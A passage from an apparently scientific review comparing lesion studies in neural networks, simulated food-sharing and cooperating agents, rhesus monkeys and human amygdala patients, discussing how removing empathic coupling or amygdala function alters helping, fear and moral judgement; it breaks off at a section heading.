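An agent damaged after training might stop helping others fairly soon but refrain from hurting them for much longer, whereas one damaged before training would never have learned either habit. In the learning rule based on Blair's theory, the value of a harmful act changes only after the agent commits one. An agent that has learned not to hurt others seldom does so, and therefore seldom discovers that their distress no longer bothers it. Byrnes's account suggests that this restraint would fade sooner, because he thinks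 people can get rewards and punishments merely by imagining a situation. The agent could then discover the change by thinking about harm.

### Developmental disorders and adult damage

Neuropsychologists have often described developmental disorders as if they were adult injuries, with one part faulty and the rest normal. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith use the term Residual Normality for the assumption that the rest of the system develops normally despite the fault. They doubt it because the parts of a developing brain learn together, and one may take over another's work or depend on its output. In *The Clue Is in the Genes . . . Or Is It?*, Karmiloff-Smith adds that the specialised areas of an adult brain may result from development, so damage to them reveals little about how an infant's brain starts out.

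The psychologists Jackson and Coltheart had defended the older approach by separating what is wrong with a person's mind now from how it came to be wrong. On their view, a stroke and a genetic fault can leave two people with the same broken component. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith accept the distinction but reply that calling one component broken usually also implies that the others work normally, which needs separate evidence. People with Williams syndrome, for example, scored in the normal range on standard tests of face recognition, but later tests showed that they relied unusually heavily on single features.

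Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith applied the same kinds of damage to their past-tense network before and after training to find out how much development matters. The intact network got every trained verb right, including exceptions such as "go", which becomes "went".

| Damage | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Removing connections | Losing 80% lowers regular verbs to about 90% correct | Losing 2.5% has the same effect |
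| Adding noise to the middle layer | Noise of 0.2 prevents all learning | Some ability survives noise of 0.7 |
| Making units react more sharply | Little effect | Exceptions fall from 100% to 30%; regular verbs dip slightly |

(The noise figures are standard deviations, for units whose activity runs from 0 to 1. Noise in the "before" condition continued throughout training.)

Removing connections from a trained network also removes stored knowledge, while an untrained network can still learn with the connections that remain. Noise does more harm early because the network never gets a reliable version of what it has to learn. Even when early and late noise had both lowered accuracy on regular verbs to roughly 90 per cent, the network with early noise got 69 per cent of exceptions right and the one with late noise got 79 per cent.

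The second network had two routes from input to output, a simple direct one and a slower one through a middle layer. In normal training, the direct route came to contribute more to regular verbs and the other route more to exceptions. When Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith damaged one route before training, the other took over part of its job, and the network did worse on all kinds of verb. Residual Normality therefore did not hold in this network. It could hold in a network where one route processed only an object's identity and the other only its position, because neither would have the information to replace the other.

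These results come from work on verbs, and the conclusion about children is still disputed. *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003) replies that no developmental disorder provides evidence for a fundamentally different final organisation, and that the existing evidence favours Residual Normality. Westermann and Mareschal (2002) object to the choice of network, arguing that an undamaged model must develop as children do before its damaged versions can explain a disorder. Likewise, early damage to an agent with social drives is hard to interpret if the intact agent never goes through anything like a child's social development.

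*Commentary on Thomas*, a more sympathetic reply, argues instead that a double dissociation does not prove that two abilities have separate circuits. Its example is a single network that handled both regular and irregular verbs. Deleting connections hurt irregular verbs most, while degrading the sound of the regular ending hurt regular verbs most. The network showed these opposite deficits even though it had no separate part for each kind of verb.

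Training cannot alter a simulated agent's innate circuits, so they satisfy Residual Normality by construction, but the learned parts are not guaranteed to. An agent that grows up without sympathy may still learn to help partners who return favours, and would then appear normal in a careless test. The food-sharing setup avoids this problem because the partner has no food to give back.

### Monkeys with early and late lesions

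Experiments on rhesus monkeys show that age at injury can reverse a social effect. Emery and colleagues compared six adult males with amygdala lesions to six unoperated ones. The lesioned monkeys were friendlier and less anxious, especially at first meetings, and normal monkeys were friendlier to them in return. Emery and colleagues think this happened because the lesioned monkeys had lost the caution monkeys usually show toward strangers.

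Lesions at two weeks of age had a different result. In *Increased Social Fear and Decreased Fear of Objects in Monkeys*, Prather, Lavenex and colleagues (2001) operated on three infants, returned them to their mothers and compared them with three controls. Months later the lesioned infants took food from beside a rubber snake without delay, much as adults with lesions do. But when they met other infants, every lesioned infant grimaced in fear and screamed more than any of the controls.

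In *The Development of Social Behavior Following Neonatal Amygdala Lesions in Rhesus Monkeys*, Bauman, Lavenex and colleagues (2004) repeated the experiment with 24 infants and again found more fear in social encounters. But the lesioned infants were interested in others and developed the normal range of social behaviour. In *The Impact of Early Amygdala Damage on Juvenile Rhesus Macaque Social Behavior*, Bliss-Moreau, Moadab and colleagues (2013) tested the same group at about two years old and found that the differences had become less striking, so age at testing matters as well as age at injury. The lesioned juveniles now gave fewer friendly and aggressive signals and spent less time with familiar companions.

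Prather and colleagues suggest that the adults had already learned to read and produce social signals and had stored this knowledge outside the amygdala, while the infants had to face other monkeys without that knowledge. *The amygdala, social behavior, and danger detection* (2003) reviews both sets of experiments and concludes that monkeys do not need the amygdala to acquire social knowledge. This conclusion weakens the explanation, and the cause of the reversal remains unsettled.

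Amygdala damage can have similar effects whether it occurs in infancy or adulthood. Kazama and Bachevalier taught monkeys which object in each of 60 pairs hid food, then let them eat one of the foods until they were full. Normal monkeys switched to objects that hid a different food. Monkeys with amygdala lesions from infancy learned the pairs as well as normal monkeys but were much worse at switching, and their impairment resembled that of monkeys with adult lesions.

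Reversible lesions offer another way to separate the effects of losing a part from the effects of growing up without it. Emory Health Sciences reports that researchers temporarily silenced the amygdala in two infant monkeys. The animals froze less and were less anxious under social stress, but fewer behaviours changed than after permanent lesions in infancy. This fits the idea that some effects of an early lesion build up during development, though two animals are weak evidence. A programmer can easily do the same to an artificial agent by setting a signal to zero for an hour and then restoring it.

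The monkey results are also a demanding test of any circuit that includes the amygdala. The same simulated lesion should make an agent bolder with strangers if done late and more fearful of them if done early, while reducing its fear of objects in both cases. Byrnes's compassion / spite circuit has no term for fear of strangers, so an experimenter would have to add one before running this test.

### Controls

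A sham lesion puts the agent through the whole procedure but leaves the part working (x → x). Bliss-Moreau and colleagues' sham-operated monkeys had an incision down to the skull and spent as long under anaesthetic as the others, but received no toxin. Machado and Bachevalier (2006), in *The Impact of Selective Amygdala, Orbital Frontal Cortex, or Hippocampal Formation Lesions*, found that sham-operated adults behaved more anxiously, avoidantly and aggressively after surgery. Without that group, they could have wrongly attributed these changes to the lesions. In software, a sham lesion can reveal side effects of saving and reloading the agent, which may clear its short-term memory or restart its learning schedule.

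Random lesions of equal size test whether the location of the damage matters, or whether any damage would impair social behaviour before other behaviour. Bauman and colleagues gave a third of their monkeys lesions of the hippocampus, a neighbouring structure important for memory, and those monkeys did not show the same fear. In a network, the experimenter can remove the same number of randomly chosen connections, and should do so many times because one random lesion may remove vital connections. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith repeated each late lesion ten times in each of six networks. Size is harder to define for a drive, which may be a single line of code. One solution is to match lesions by how much they reduce the agent's total reward.

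The experimenter should also remove a non-social drive, such as hunger, in a separate agent. Losing any large source of reward might make an agent sluggish or slow its learning, and an inactive agent looks unsociable. If the agent without hunger neglects itself but still feeds its partner, while the agent without sympathy feeds itself but neglects its partner, a general loss of motivation cannot explain both results.

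Finally, the experimenter has to check that the damaged agent can still move, learn and plan. Two of Machado and Bachevalier's monkeys had accidental damage to the putamen, a structure involved in movement, and had weak limbs during recovery. That weakness, rather than a loss of sociability, might make a monkey approach others less. Kazama and Bachevalier could rule out a general learning problem because their lesioned monkeys had mastered the 60 pairs, and they also checked that these monkeys ate normal amounts. To test planning, the experimenter can put food behind a barrier. If the agent takes a detour to feed itself but won't take the same detour to feed its partner, it can plan well enough.

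## Damage experiments on agents that help one another

Three research groups have built agents that help or cooperate with a partner, then removed or weakened whatever made them do so. A laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) has instead damaged the trained networks of agents that chase a partner or coordinate with one. None of these researchers set out to match their agents to a group of patients.

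### Helping with and without coupling

In homeostatic coupling, another agent's bodily need counts as part of an agent's own need. To find out whether helping depends on it, Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, trained four versions of the food-sharing agent:

- a version with no empathy, which could not see the partner's energy and gained nothing from it
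- a "cognitive" version, which saw the partner's energy but gained nothing from it
- an "affective" version, which had the coupling, at a weight of 0.5, but could not see the partner's energy
- a "full" version, which had both the coupling and the view of the partner's energy

The task is modelled on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy drops to Low with a probability of 0.1 at each step and stays there until the agent gets food. At every step, the agent with the food chooses whether to eat it or pass it to the other agent. A run lasts 2,000 steps but ends early if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

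The need D is about 0.05 when energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low, so it is clear in advance that a selfish agent should eat rather than pass. Eating keeps its energy High for certain. Passing carries a 10 per cent chance of a drop, which raises its expected D by about 0.29, and a selfish agent gets nothing in return. For an agent coupled at 0.5, feeding a hungry partner lowers D by about 1.47, five times the expected rise from the risk of a drop.

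Over 20 runs of each version, partners in the two versions without coupling starved as quickly at the end of training as at the start. In both coupled versions, both agents stayed alive for long periods. The full version passed food mainly when the partner was hungry. The affective version, which could not observe the partner's energy, passed food very often and kept the partner oversupplied.

The affective version has intact concern but poor information, a combination that no agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma study had. Together with the cognitive version, it comes close to a double dissociation, since an agent without the coupling stops helping, while one without the view still helps but times it badly. But the cognitive version never passes food, so the experiment can't show that it would have timed its help well.

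Yoshida and Man repeated the comparison in two larger worlds. The first is a row of five positions with food at one end and the partner stuck at the other, so the agent has to carry food across and hand it over. Energy is now a continuous quantity with a set point of zero, and need is the square of the distance from that point, so overfeeding the partner also does harm. The second world is an open field where both agents move about and find food. An agent that runs low on energy, or has a random accident, cannot move again until its partner feeds it. In both worlds, only the coupled versions learned to help, again over 20 runs each.

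Even a selfish agent in the field has some reason to keep its partner alive, because it may later need rescuing itself. That reason is weak because each agent has only a 1-in-2,000 chance of an accident at each step while both can move, and the learning algorithm discounts a reward 100 steps away to little more than a third of its immediate value. A selfish agent might learn to help if accidents were more frequent or later rewards were discounted less.

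### Reading need from an expression

In the 2024 experiments, the simulator gave the agent an exact reading of its partner's hunger. Real animals must infer this from faces, voices and posture, so in their 2025 paper Yoshida and Man gave each agent an outward expression. This is a list of five numbers that a fixed random network computes from the agent's energy. Both agents have the same network, just as all members of a species have roughly the same facial muscles.

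The agent has access to its own energy and expression, and uses them to train a second network, the decoder, to infer energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to the partner's expression and treats the output as the partner's energy. This is close to Byrnes's proposal that a predictor trained on the observer's own body later reads other people's feelings. Yoshida and Man's decoder never trains on the partner, so it needs no switch to stop it from learning at the wrong moments.

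They also ran a control in which the decoder kept its random initial settings. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the five-position world, with 95 per cent confidence intervals over 20 runs.

| Version of the agent | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, given the raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, given the decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
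| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, given the raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, given the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at the set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the cognitive agents' scores are roughly what they would be with no help. Training the decoder made a clear difference to the full version, but its benefit to the affective version is uncertain because the two intervals overlap widely.

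Yoshida and Man were surprised that coupled agents with an untrained decoder helped at all, and they saw nothing like it in the simpler food-sharing task. They suspect that it is related to energy being continuous. A plausible explanation is that even a random decoder's output changes with the partner's energy, and in some runs feeding the partner happens to move that output in the rewarding direction. The very wide intervals would fit a mixture of successful and failed runs.

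An untrained predictor is therefore not equivalent to a missing one. To learn what an agent does without any reading of its partner, an experimenter has to remove the signal or replace it with an unrelated one.

### Cutting the coupling in a working agent

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, did cut the coupling, in an agent small enough for him to inspect every step of its reasoning. The agent does not learn. It follows a hand-written program that imagines the results of each possible sequence of actions, scores them by its own predicted internal state and carries out the best one. Distress is the amount by which energy falls short of a set point, and the coupling adds the partner's distress to the agent's own:

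d = d(self) + λ × d(other)

Sanyal's first task is a single choice. The agent has 0.55 energy and one item of food. It can eat the food, pass it to a partner with 0.20 energy, or do nothing. Because there is only one step, he could calculate exactly where the preference changes. The agent eats the food if λ is below about 0.91 and passes it if λ is above that. Eating leaves the agent at 0.79 and the partner at 0.19. Passing leaves them at 0.54 and 0.44, so the agent ends with 0.25 less energy if it helps than if it eats.

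The second task requires planning. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard between them. It plans ten steps ahead in an 18-step episode. Without coupling, it fetches the food, eats it and idles while the partner declines. With coupling, it fetches the food, carries it the length of the corridor and hands it over at step 9. Its final energy is 0.605, compared with 0.745 when it keeps the food.

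Sanyal then applied three lesions to the coupled agent. In the corridor they gave these results:

| Lesion | Help rate | Partner's final energy | Step at which food is passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | 1 | 0.27 | 9 |
| Coupling switched off | 0 | 0.02 | never |
| Coupling fed a wrong partner signal | 0 | 0.02 | never |

The one-step task gave the same help rates. Switching the coupling off sets λ to zero, which makes the agent selfish again, so that result was known in advance. The wrong-signal lesion is more informative because the coupling stays at full strength and only the signal it carries is false. If any extra distress were enough to make the agent hand over food, the agent with this lesion would have kept helping.

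Sanyal ran every condition with 64 random seeds. Within each condition, the behaviour was the same every time, because nothing in the tasks is random. A help rate of 1 therefore means that one fixed sequence of events includes a handover, and the 64 runs provide no more statistical evidence than one.

### Weakening concern by degrees

In the one-step task, Sanyal set λ to 0.95, just above the switching point, so weakening the coupling by 5 per cent would have stopped the help as completely as removing it. In the corridor task, he tried λ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and when the task used little energy, the agent helped at every value from 0.25 upwards. The effect of a given λ therefore depends on the task, and an experimenter couldn't say that an agent at 0.5 has half the concern of a healthy person.

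Sanyal also made survival harder by changing how much energy agents used to move and stay alive, and how much energy food restored. At the medium and high levels of difficulty, no value of λ produced any help. An agent with intact coupling can therefore behave like a lesioned one because its circumstances are too hard. Before comparing a lesioned agent with patients, researchers would have to show that the intact agent helps in the chosen task.

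The Prisoner's Dilemma agents stopped cooperating more gradually. When Albarracin and colleagues gave both players the same λ, mutual cooperation fell from 99 per cent of rounds at λ = 0.7 to 83 per cent at 0.5, 53 per cent at 0.4 and 20 per cent at 0.3. These agents choose with some randomness, and without it the switch would be sudden, like Sanyal's.

They also tested what happens when only one player lacks concern. An agent with λ at 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner that betrayed it almost every time, and it earned about five points less per round than the partner, nearly the largest gap the game allows. Its predictions of the partner could improve with experience, but λ was fixed, so it could not withdraw its concern. An experimenter who scored lesions by the agent's own total payoff could easily record the loss of concern as an improvement.

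### The objection that the result is built in

Sanyal's agent scores plans only by its own internal state, which its partner can affect only through the coupling. With λ at zero, the partner's condition cannot influence any choice, so a reader could have predicted the loss of helping from the program's design without running it.

Sanyal concedes that his results in the λ = 0 conditions do not rule out that observing another's need could lead to help in a richer system. But he argues that the simplicity is useful. The lesion leaves the planner, the available actions and the scoring rule unchanged, so the change in behaviour can come only from the coupling. Across his four conditions, the cognitive agent behaved identically to the selfish one, and the full agent behaved identically to the affective one. He takes these matches as confirmation that the coupling alone makes the difference.

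He also denies that coupling is a reward for helping under another name, since his scoring rule contains no separate term for the partner's welfare. This part of the defence is weaker because the partner's distress still lowers the score. One of the score's four quantities, which he calls body-budget error, is the coupled distress d with a weight of −0.4, so each unit of the partner's distress lowers the score by 0.4 × λ through that quantity alone. This contribution is small in the one-step task, where coupling changes the score for passing relative to eating by 0.477 and body-budget error accounts for only 0.019 of that. Most of the rest comes through valence, the program's measure of how good or bad its state is, which also depends on the coupled distress. The partner's distress affects the score less directly than it would through an explicit welfare term, but an agent with such a term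 would also pass the food.

The objection applies to the other two studies in a milder form. Yoshida and Man's cognitive agent had the partner's energy among its inputs and could have learned to act on it, but their analysis shows that it had no reason to in the food-sharing task. Albarracin and colleagues' selfish agents did predict their partner's moves, but in the main comparison they looked only one round ahead. Within a single round, betrayal earns 5 points instead of 3 against a partner who cooperates and 1 instead of 0 against one who betrays, so a selfish agent should betray whatever it predicts.

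Predicting how a partner will respond can affect an agent's choices when it looks further ahead. Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent at λ = 0.3 with a partner that always copied the agent's previous move. The agent cooperated in 47 per cent of rounds when it looked one round ahead and in 95 per cent when it looked two rounds ahead. A completely selfish agent that looks two rounds ahead should also cooperate under these payoffs, because cooperating and then betraying the partner earns 3 + 5 = 8 points, while betraying it twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. If the agent planned afresh every round, it would keep postponing the betrayal and would look cooperative throughout without any concern for its partner.

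So the claim that observation without concern never produces help holds only where helping does not benefit the helper. The more substantial findings are about coupling, which made the partner's need count as the agent's own. With it, Yoshida and Man's agents learned to carry food across a room and to recognize a hungry partner, though nobody rewarded them for the carrying or taught them what a hungry partner looks like. But the agents had an easier problem than people do, because the partner's need affected them at every step, wherever they stood. They could not get relief by looking away, as Byrnes expects people can.

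### Damaging what an agent has learned about its partner

The UCLA experiments damaged trained networks and left the reward function unchanged. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, started with pairs of mice that met freely in a cage. They recorded simultaneously from both animals' dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area in the upper middle part of the frontal lobes. The recordings covered 9,006 excitatory neurons from 13 pairs and 3,331 inhibitory neurons from 14 pairs.

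Zhang and colleagues then looked for activity that the two brains had in common. They found a weighted combination of neurons in each mouse such that the two combinations rose and fell together as strongly as possible, then a second pair independent of the first, and so on. They kept the pairs that matched better than chance, which they estimated by shifting one recording in time. These shared dimensions accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in the inhibitory neurons' activity and 5 per cent in the excitatory neurons'. They found no shared dimensions when a solid divider separated the mice.

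The experimenters then trained two artificial agents, each with a recurrent network of 256 units. The explorer earned reward for visiting new tiles, and the chaser for visiting tiles and colliding with the explorer to block it. After training, their networks also had shared dimensions. Agents trained without the collision reward had almost none, even when they could see each other.

For the lesion, Zhang and colleagues took the chaser's ten strongest shared dimensions and deleted them from its activity before the network chose an action. If r is the list of the units' activities and the columns of W are the ten directions, the operation is

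r → r − WWᵀr

The lesion leaves activity at right angles to those directions unchanged. The lesioned chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less of the time and stayed further away. Deleting a similar amount of randomly chosen activity had no significant effect on any of these measures, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* describes the result as direct evidence that synchronised neural patterns drive social interaction, but a narrower reading is safer. The shared dimensions carried an especially strong representation of what the partner was doing, so deleting them probably left the chaser with a poor idea of where the explorer was. A chaser that can't track its target will miss it, whether or not synchrony itself matters. All three measures also concern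 the explorer. Showing a dissociation would require evidence that the chaser still found new tiles as well as before.

The chaser's reward for collisions was the same after the lesion, so its drive to collide with the other agent survived, though that drive is not compassion and may not count as a social drive at all. In the mice, too, the pairs that fought more had more shared activity in their inhibitory neurons. Shared activity seems to accompany close attention to another individual, whether friendly or hostile.

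A second study from the laboratory damaged both a brain and a network. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, trained pairs of mice to poke their noses into separate ports within 3 seconds of each other, a window later shortened to 0.75 seconds. Both mice got water if they succeeded, and neither did if they failed. About three-quarters of the pairs learned to do better than chance. They approached the partner's side, waited for the partner and touched noses through holes in the divider before poking. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex made the mice less successful and their timing less precise.

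Artificial agents given a similar task also learned to wait for a distant partner. Some of their units became active when the agents decided to hold back and others when they decided to go ahead, and disrupting these units also impaired cooperation. UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* mentions earlier work by the same laboratory linking the anterior cingulate to the way animals help others in pain. The nose-poke task involves no such help. Each mouse needs its partner to get its own water, and a perfectly selfish animal would do just as well, so Jiang and colleagues damaged the ability to coordinate rather than a drive to help.

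Their design is still the closest of these to a comparison with patients, because it tests a damaged brain and a damaged agent on the same kind of task. But a fall in cooperation after both lesions is only a loose match, because many kinds of damage would lower the score in a task that requires an agent to watch, wait and act within three-quarters of a second.

### Knowing without caring

Yoshida and Man's cognitive agent and Albarracin and colleagues' selfish predictor both had information about a partner but did nothing to help the partner. This resembles one part of the profile of psychopathy, though neither team makes that comparison. Sanyal states that his simulation "is not evidence that synthetic agents are empathic".

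The resemblance is weak evidence for any particular circuit, partly because indifference is easy to produce. A chess program predicts its opponent's moves without any concern for the opponent, but that doesn't make it a model of psychopathy. The agents above failed to help when the coupling was missing, when it carried a false signal, and when sharing food would have left them too much worse off. A person watching only the corridor could not tell these cases apart. By an equally loose standard, the affective agent that feeds its partner regardless of need could count as a model of the indiscriminate friendliness in Williams syndrome.

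It is also unclear how much the cognitive agents learned about their partners. Yoshida and Man gave the network the partner's energy level as an input, but the food-sharing agent could not increase its reward by using it, and training does little to make a network preserve an input that never increases reward. People with psychopathy who read others well enough to manipulate them do much more than receive such an input. The evidence of learning is stronger in the work of Albarracin and colleagues, whose prediction module did learn to tell a cooperative partner from a selfish one.

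A fairer test would make it useful for the agent to know how hungry its partner is. Suppose the partner guards a second store of food and leaves it only when no longer hungry. An agent that can read the partner's hunger would benefit from waiting until then, or even from feeding the partner so that it leaves. If a lesioned agent did this as skilfully as an intact one but let the partner starve once the second store was empty, that would show that it could still read the partner's need but had lost its concern. A measure of kindness based only on the amount of food passed would count the earlier feeding, even though the agent did it only to reach the second store.

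## The pattern after amygdala damage

Damage to both amygdalas and little else is extremely rare. Most of the evidence comes from one woman in the United States, known as S.M., and a handful of women in South Africa, all with Urbach-Wiethe disease. On some tasks S.M. and the South African women show opposite patterns, so no single damaged agent could match all of these patients.

### Recognising fear

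S.M. has complete lesions of the amygdala on both sides. Her IQ, memory, language and perception are in the normal range, but she is very poor at recognising fear in faces. *Fear and the human amygdala* (1995) found that damage on one side does not cause this problem, and that S.M. can still tell whose face she is looking at.

*A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage* (2005) attributes S.M.'s difficulty recognising fear to where she looks, although a more obvious explanation is that the amygdala decodes fearful expressions. S.M. does not look at people's eyes of her own accord, whatever their expression, and the eyes are the most important feature for identifying fear. When the experimenters told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear as well as people without amygdala damage.

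In *Impaired fixation to eyes following amygdala damage arises from abnormal bottom-up attention*, Kennedy and Adolphs (2010) found that S.M. looked at the eyes 26 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for five healthy women. The eye region covered 22 per cent of the face, so S.M. was close to chance. She looked at the eyes first in 15 per cent of trials, compared with 74 per cent for the others. When they hid the face except for a small window that followed the viewer's gaze, S.M.'s pattern of looking became normal. They concluded that visible eyes usually attract a person's gaze through the amygdala, but that a deliberate search for the eyes does not need it.

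Patients with amygdala damage can still recognise fear from cues other than faces. S.M. recognises it in posture and movement, according to *Spared ability to recognise fear from static and moving whole-body cues*. *Unimpaired discrimination of fearful prosody after amygdala lesion* reports that two other patients could hear it in voices, and that one of them did better than the control group. About half of reported amygdala patients recognise fear normally even in faces, according to *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*.

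*Bilateral amygdala damage linked to impaired ability to predict others' fear* (Cardinale, Reber and colleagues, 2021) reports a result that gaze cannot explain, because the study used written statements instead of faces. S.M. read remarks such as "I could kill you if I wanted to" and predicted how the listener would feel. According to Georgetown University's *Psychology Professor Examines Relation of Fear, Empathy*, she generally succeeded with anger, happiness and disgust but could not predict fear. Abigail Marsh, one of the researchers, suggests that people predict an emotion by imagining themselves in it, which S.M. cannot do for fear.

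Despite this, S.M. gave normal answers about whether it is acceptable to frighten other people. An agent built to match her would therefore have to misjudge when its partner is afraid but still treat frightening the partner as something to avoid.

### Threats outside and inside the body

Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues (2011), in *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, tried to frighten S.M. She had often told them she hated snakes and spiders, but in a pet shop she held a snake for over three minutes, rated her fear no higher than 2 out of 10, and asked 15 times to touch a larger, more dangerous one. In a haunted house she led a group of strangers through the dark and poked a monster in the head. Ten frightening film clips produced little or no fear, though clips chosen for other emotions made her laugh or shout in disgust. She remarked that most people would probably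 find the frightening clips scary, so she has not lost the concept of fear altogether.

Attackers have threatened her with a knife and with a gun, and she nearly died in an act of domestic violence. She remembers feeling upset and angry, but not frightened.

Danger from inside the body, however, can make people with amygdala damage panic. *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (University of Iowa, 2013) describes an experiment in which S.M. and two other women with amygdala damage took one deep breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. All three panicked, gasping and trying to pull off their masks, compared with only three of 12 healthy volunteers. Before the breath, though, many of the volunteers were sweating and their hearts were beating faster, while the patients showed no fear.

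John Wemmie, the study's senior author, had expected the opposite, because his earlier work in mice showed that the amygdala itself detects carbon dioxide. The researchers suggest that an intact amygdala may normally restrain panic. A study of three patients can't establish that, but it does show that people can panic without an amygdala.

In the Martinos Center's *It's all in the eyes*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the amygdala is not necessary for feeling or perceiving fear. She thinks its neurons more likely detect when there is something to learn about threat or reward.

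### Distance from other people

S.M. also stands unusually close to people. Her preferred distance from an experimenter was 0.34 metres, about half the average of 20 healthy people. The Transmitter's *Amygdala found to govern notion of personal space* reports that all 20 wanted more room than she did. She was comfortable even nose to nose. According to HospiMedica's *fMRI reveals brain region responsible for sense of personal space*, her preferred distance did not depend on how well she knew the experimenter.

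The British Psychological Society quotes the researchers' suggestion that people may need the amygdala to learn that closeness can turn out badly, rather than to trigger an innate reaction to it. If so, S.M. lacks a learned warning, and an experimenter could imitate this in an artificial agent by deleting a predictor and leaving the reward function unchanged.

### Knowing whom to trust and investing anyway

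The South African women have damage only in the basolateral amygdala, and the central-medial part still works. Researchers have tested the same few women repeatedly for years, so the studies below do not use independent samples.

In *The human basolateral amygdala is indispensable for social experiential learning*, Rosenberger, Eisenegger and colleagues (2019) had five of these women and 17 matched controls play a 52-round trust game. In each round the player invested between 1 and 10 units with one of two partners, and the experimenters tripled the money. The generous partner always returned at least the amount invested, and the selfish partner never returned more than that amount. A second task replaced the partners with two raffle boxes that paid out on the same terms.

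| Measure | Controls | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average investment with the generous partner | 7.51 | 5.33 |
| Average investment with the selfish partner | 4.14 | 5.15 |
| Final trust in the generous partner (0–100) | 77 | 63 |
| Final trust in the selfish partner (0–100) | 24 | 35 |
| Tickets for the winning box, first and last round | 6.9 → 9.7 | 5.6 → 9.8 |
| Tickets for the losing box, first and last round | 7.7 → 2.2 | 4.6 → 7.6 |

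The patients invested about equally with both partners, although they rated the generous one as more trustworthy. Their ratings were unrelated to what they invested in the same round. In the raffle they learned to buy from the winning box, so they had not lost the general ability to learn from rewards, but they did not learn to avoid the losing box.

Rosenberger and colleagues say that the patients "completely failed" to adapt to their partners, but a sample of five is too small to support that claim. The patients' investments with the generous partner rose by an estimated 0.044 units per round, compared with 0.074 for controls, though the patients' estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gap between their ratings of the two partners was 28 points, compared with 53 for controls. The difference between the groups was not significant, but with so few patients, this does not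 show that their memory was normal.

### Refusing to sacrifice one person

Van Honk, Terburg and colleagues gave 50 written dilemmas to five patients with basolateral amygdala damage and 11 controls (*Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, 2022). In the best known, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. All the controls would divert it, but none of the patients would. In another, sacrificing one person in a vaccine test would save millions. Ten of the 11 controls agreed to the sacrifice, and none of the patients did.

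In dilemmas that involved a sacrifice, the patients said yes 61 percentage points less often than the controls. The two groups differed little on other moral dilemmas and on decisions with no moral content. The patients understood what would happen if they refused, but four of the five said they could not do it because it was too upsetting or painful, or in their words "hurts too much".

Van Honk and colleagues explain this with two ways of making a choice. A model-free system gives each action a stored value learned from experience. A model-based system works out what the action will lead to and values that outcome. Studies of rats link the basolateral amygdala with the model-based system and the central-medial amygdala with the model-free one. Van Honk and colleagues give no equation, but the idea fits on one line:

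value of the sacrifice = (1 − ω) × (−c) + ω × (N − 1) × h

Here c is the stored badness of killing, h is the value of a life, N is the number of people saved, and ω is the influence of the model-based system. If ω is zero, the agent refuses to kill however large N is. If the system is only weakened, the agent should agree once N is large enough. For example, if c is 50, h is 1 and ω is 0.1, the agent agrees once N passes 451. The patients' refusal to kill even to save millions therefore suggests that ω is very close to zero, unless they stop counting additional lives at some point.

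The patients were more flexible when nobody had to harm an identifiable person. More than half of them, like the controls, would encourage a vaccine that protected many people but made a few ill. In the formula, c would be small in such cases.

Refusing a sacrifice can also follow damage outside the basolateral amygdala. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage to the hippocampus approved of sacrifices less often than controls and were more emotionally aroused by the dilemmas. An agent that refuses may have lost the ability to choose by outcomes, or it may be unable to picture the outcome.

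### Generosity that depends on the task

Van Honk and colleagues suspect that the women do not put themselves ahead of others. They cite an earlier one-round trust game in which three of the patients invested twice as much as controls, though they expected as little back as the controls did.

In a sharing task, however, patients gave less overall than controls. Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, asked five patients and 16 controls to choose eight people, from the person closest to them (distance 1) to a random stranger (distance 100), and to divide money with each. The patients' generosity also fell more steeply with distance, and differences in empathy, personality or social network size did not explain the steeper fall.

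Economists often describe such a decline in giving as V / (1 + kN), where V is the amount given at distance zero, N is social distance and k sets how steep the decline is. A stranger at distance 100 receives half of V if k is 0.01 and a sixth of V if k is 0.05.

In a newer task, which began in November 2025, participants squeezed a handheld device to earn money for other people, without giving up any of their own. Nautilus' *How Your Brain Decides What Matters* (2026) reports that healthy people squeeze much harder for those they love, but that the women with amygdala damage squeezed just as hard for strangers. Kalenscher thinks these women cannot trade off their own benefit against other people's. Harvard psychologist Elizabeth Phelps finds the group's wider theory of the basolateral amygdala intriguing but is not yet entirely convinced.

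The simplest lesion, changing the weight an agent puts on a partner's need, cannot reproduce both results. Lowering the weight makes the agent share less, as the patients did in the 2025 study, but it cannot also make the agent give twice as much in a game where it expects little back. Raising the weight can make the agent give more in that game, but it cannot also make the agent share less.

### Two different lesions

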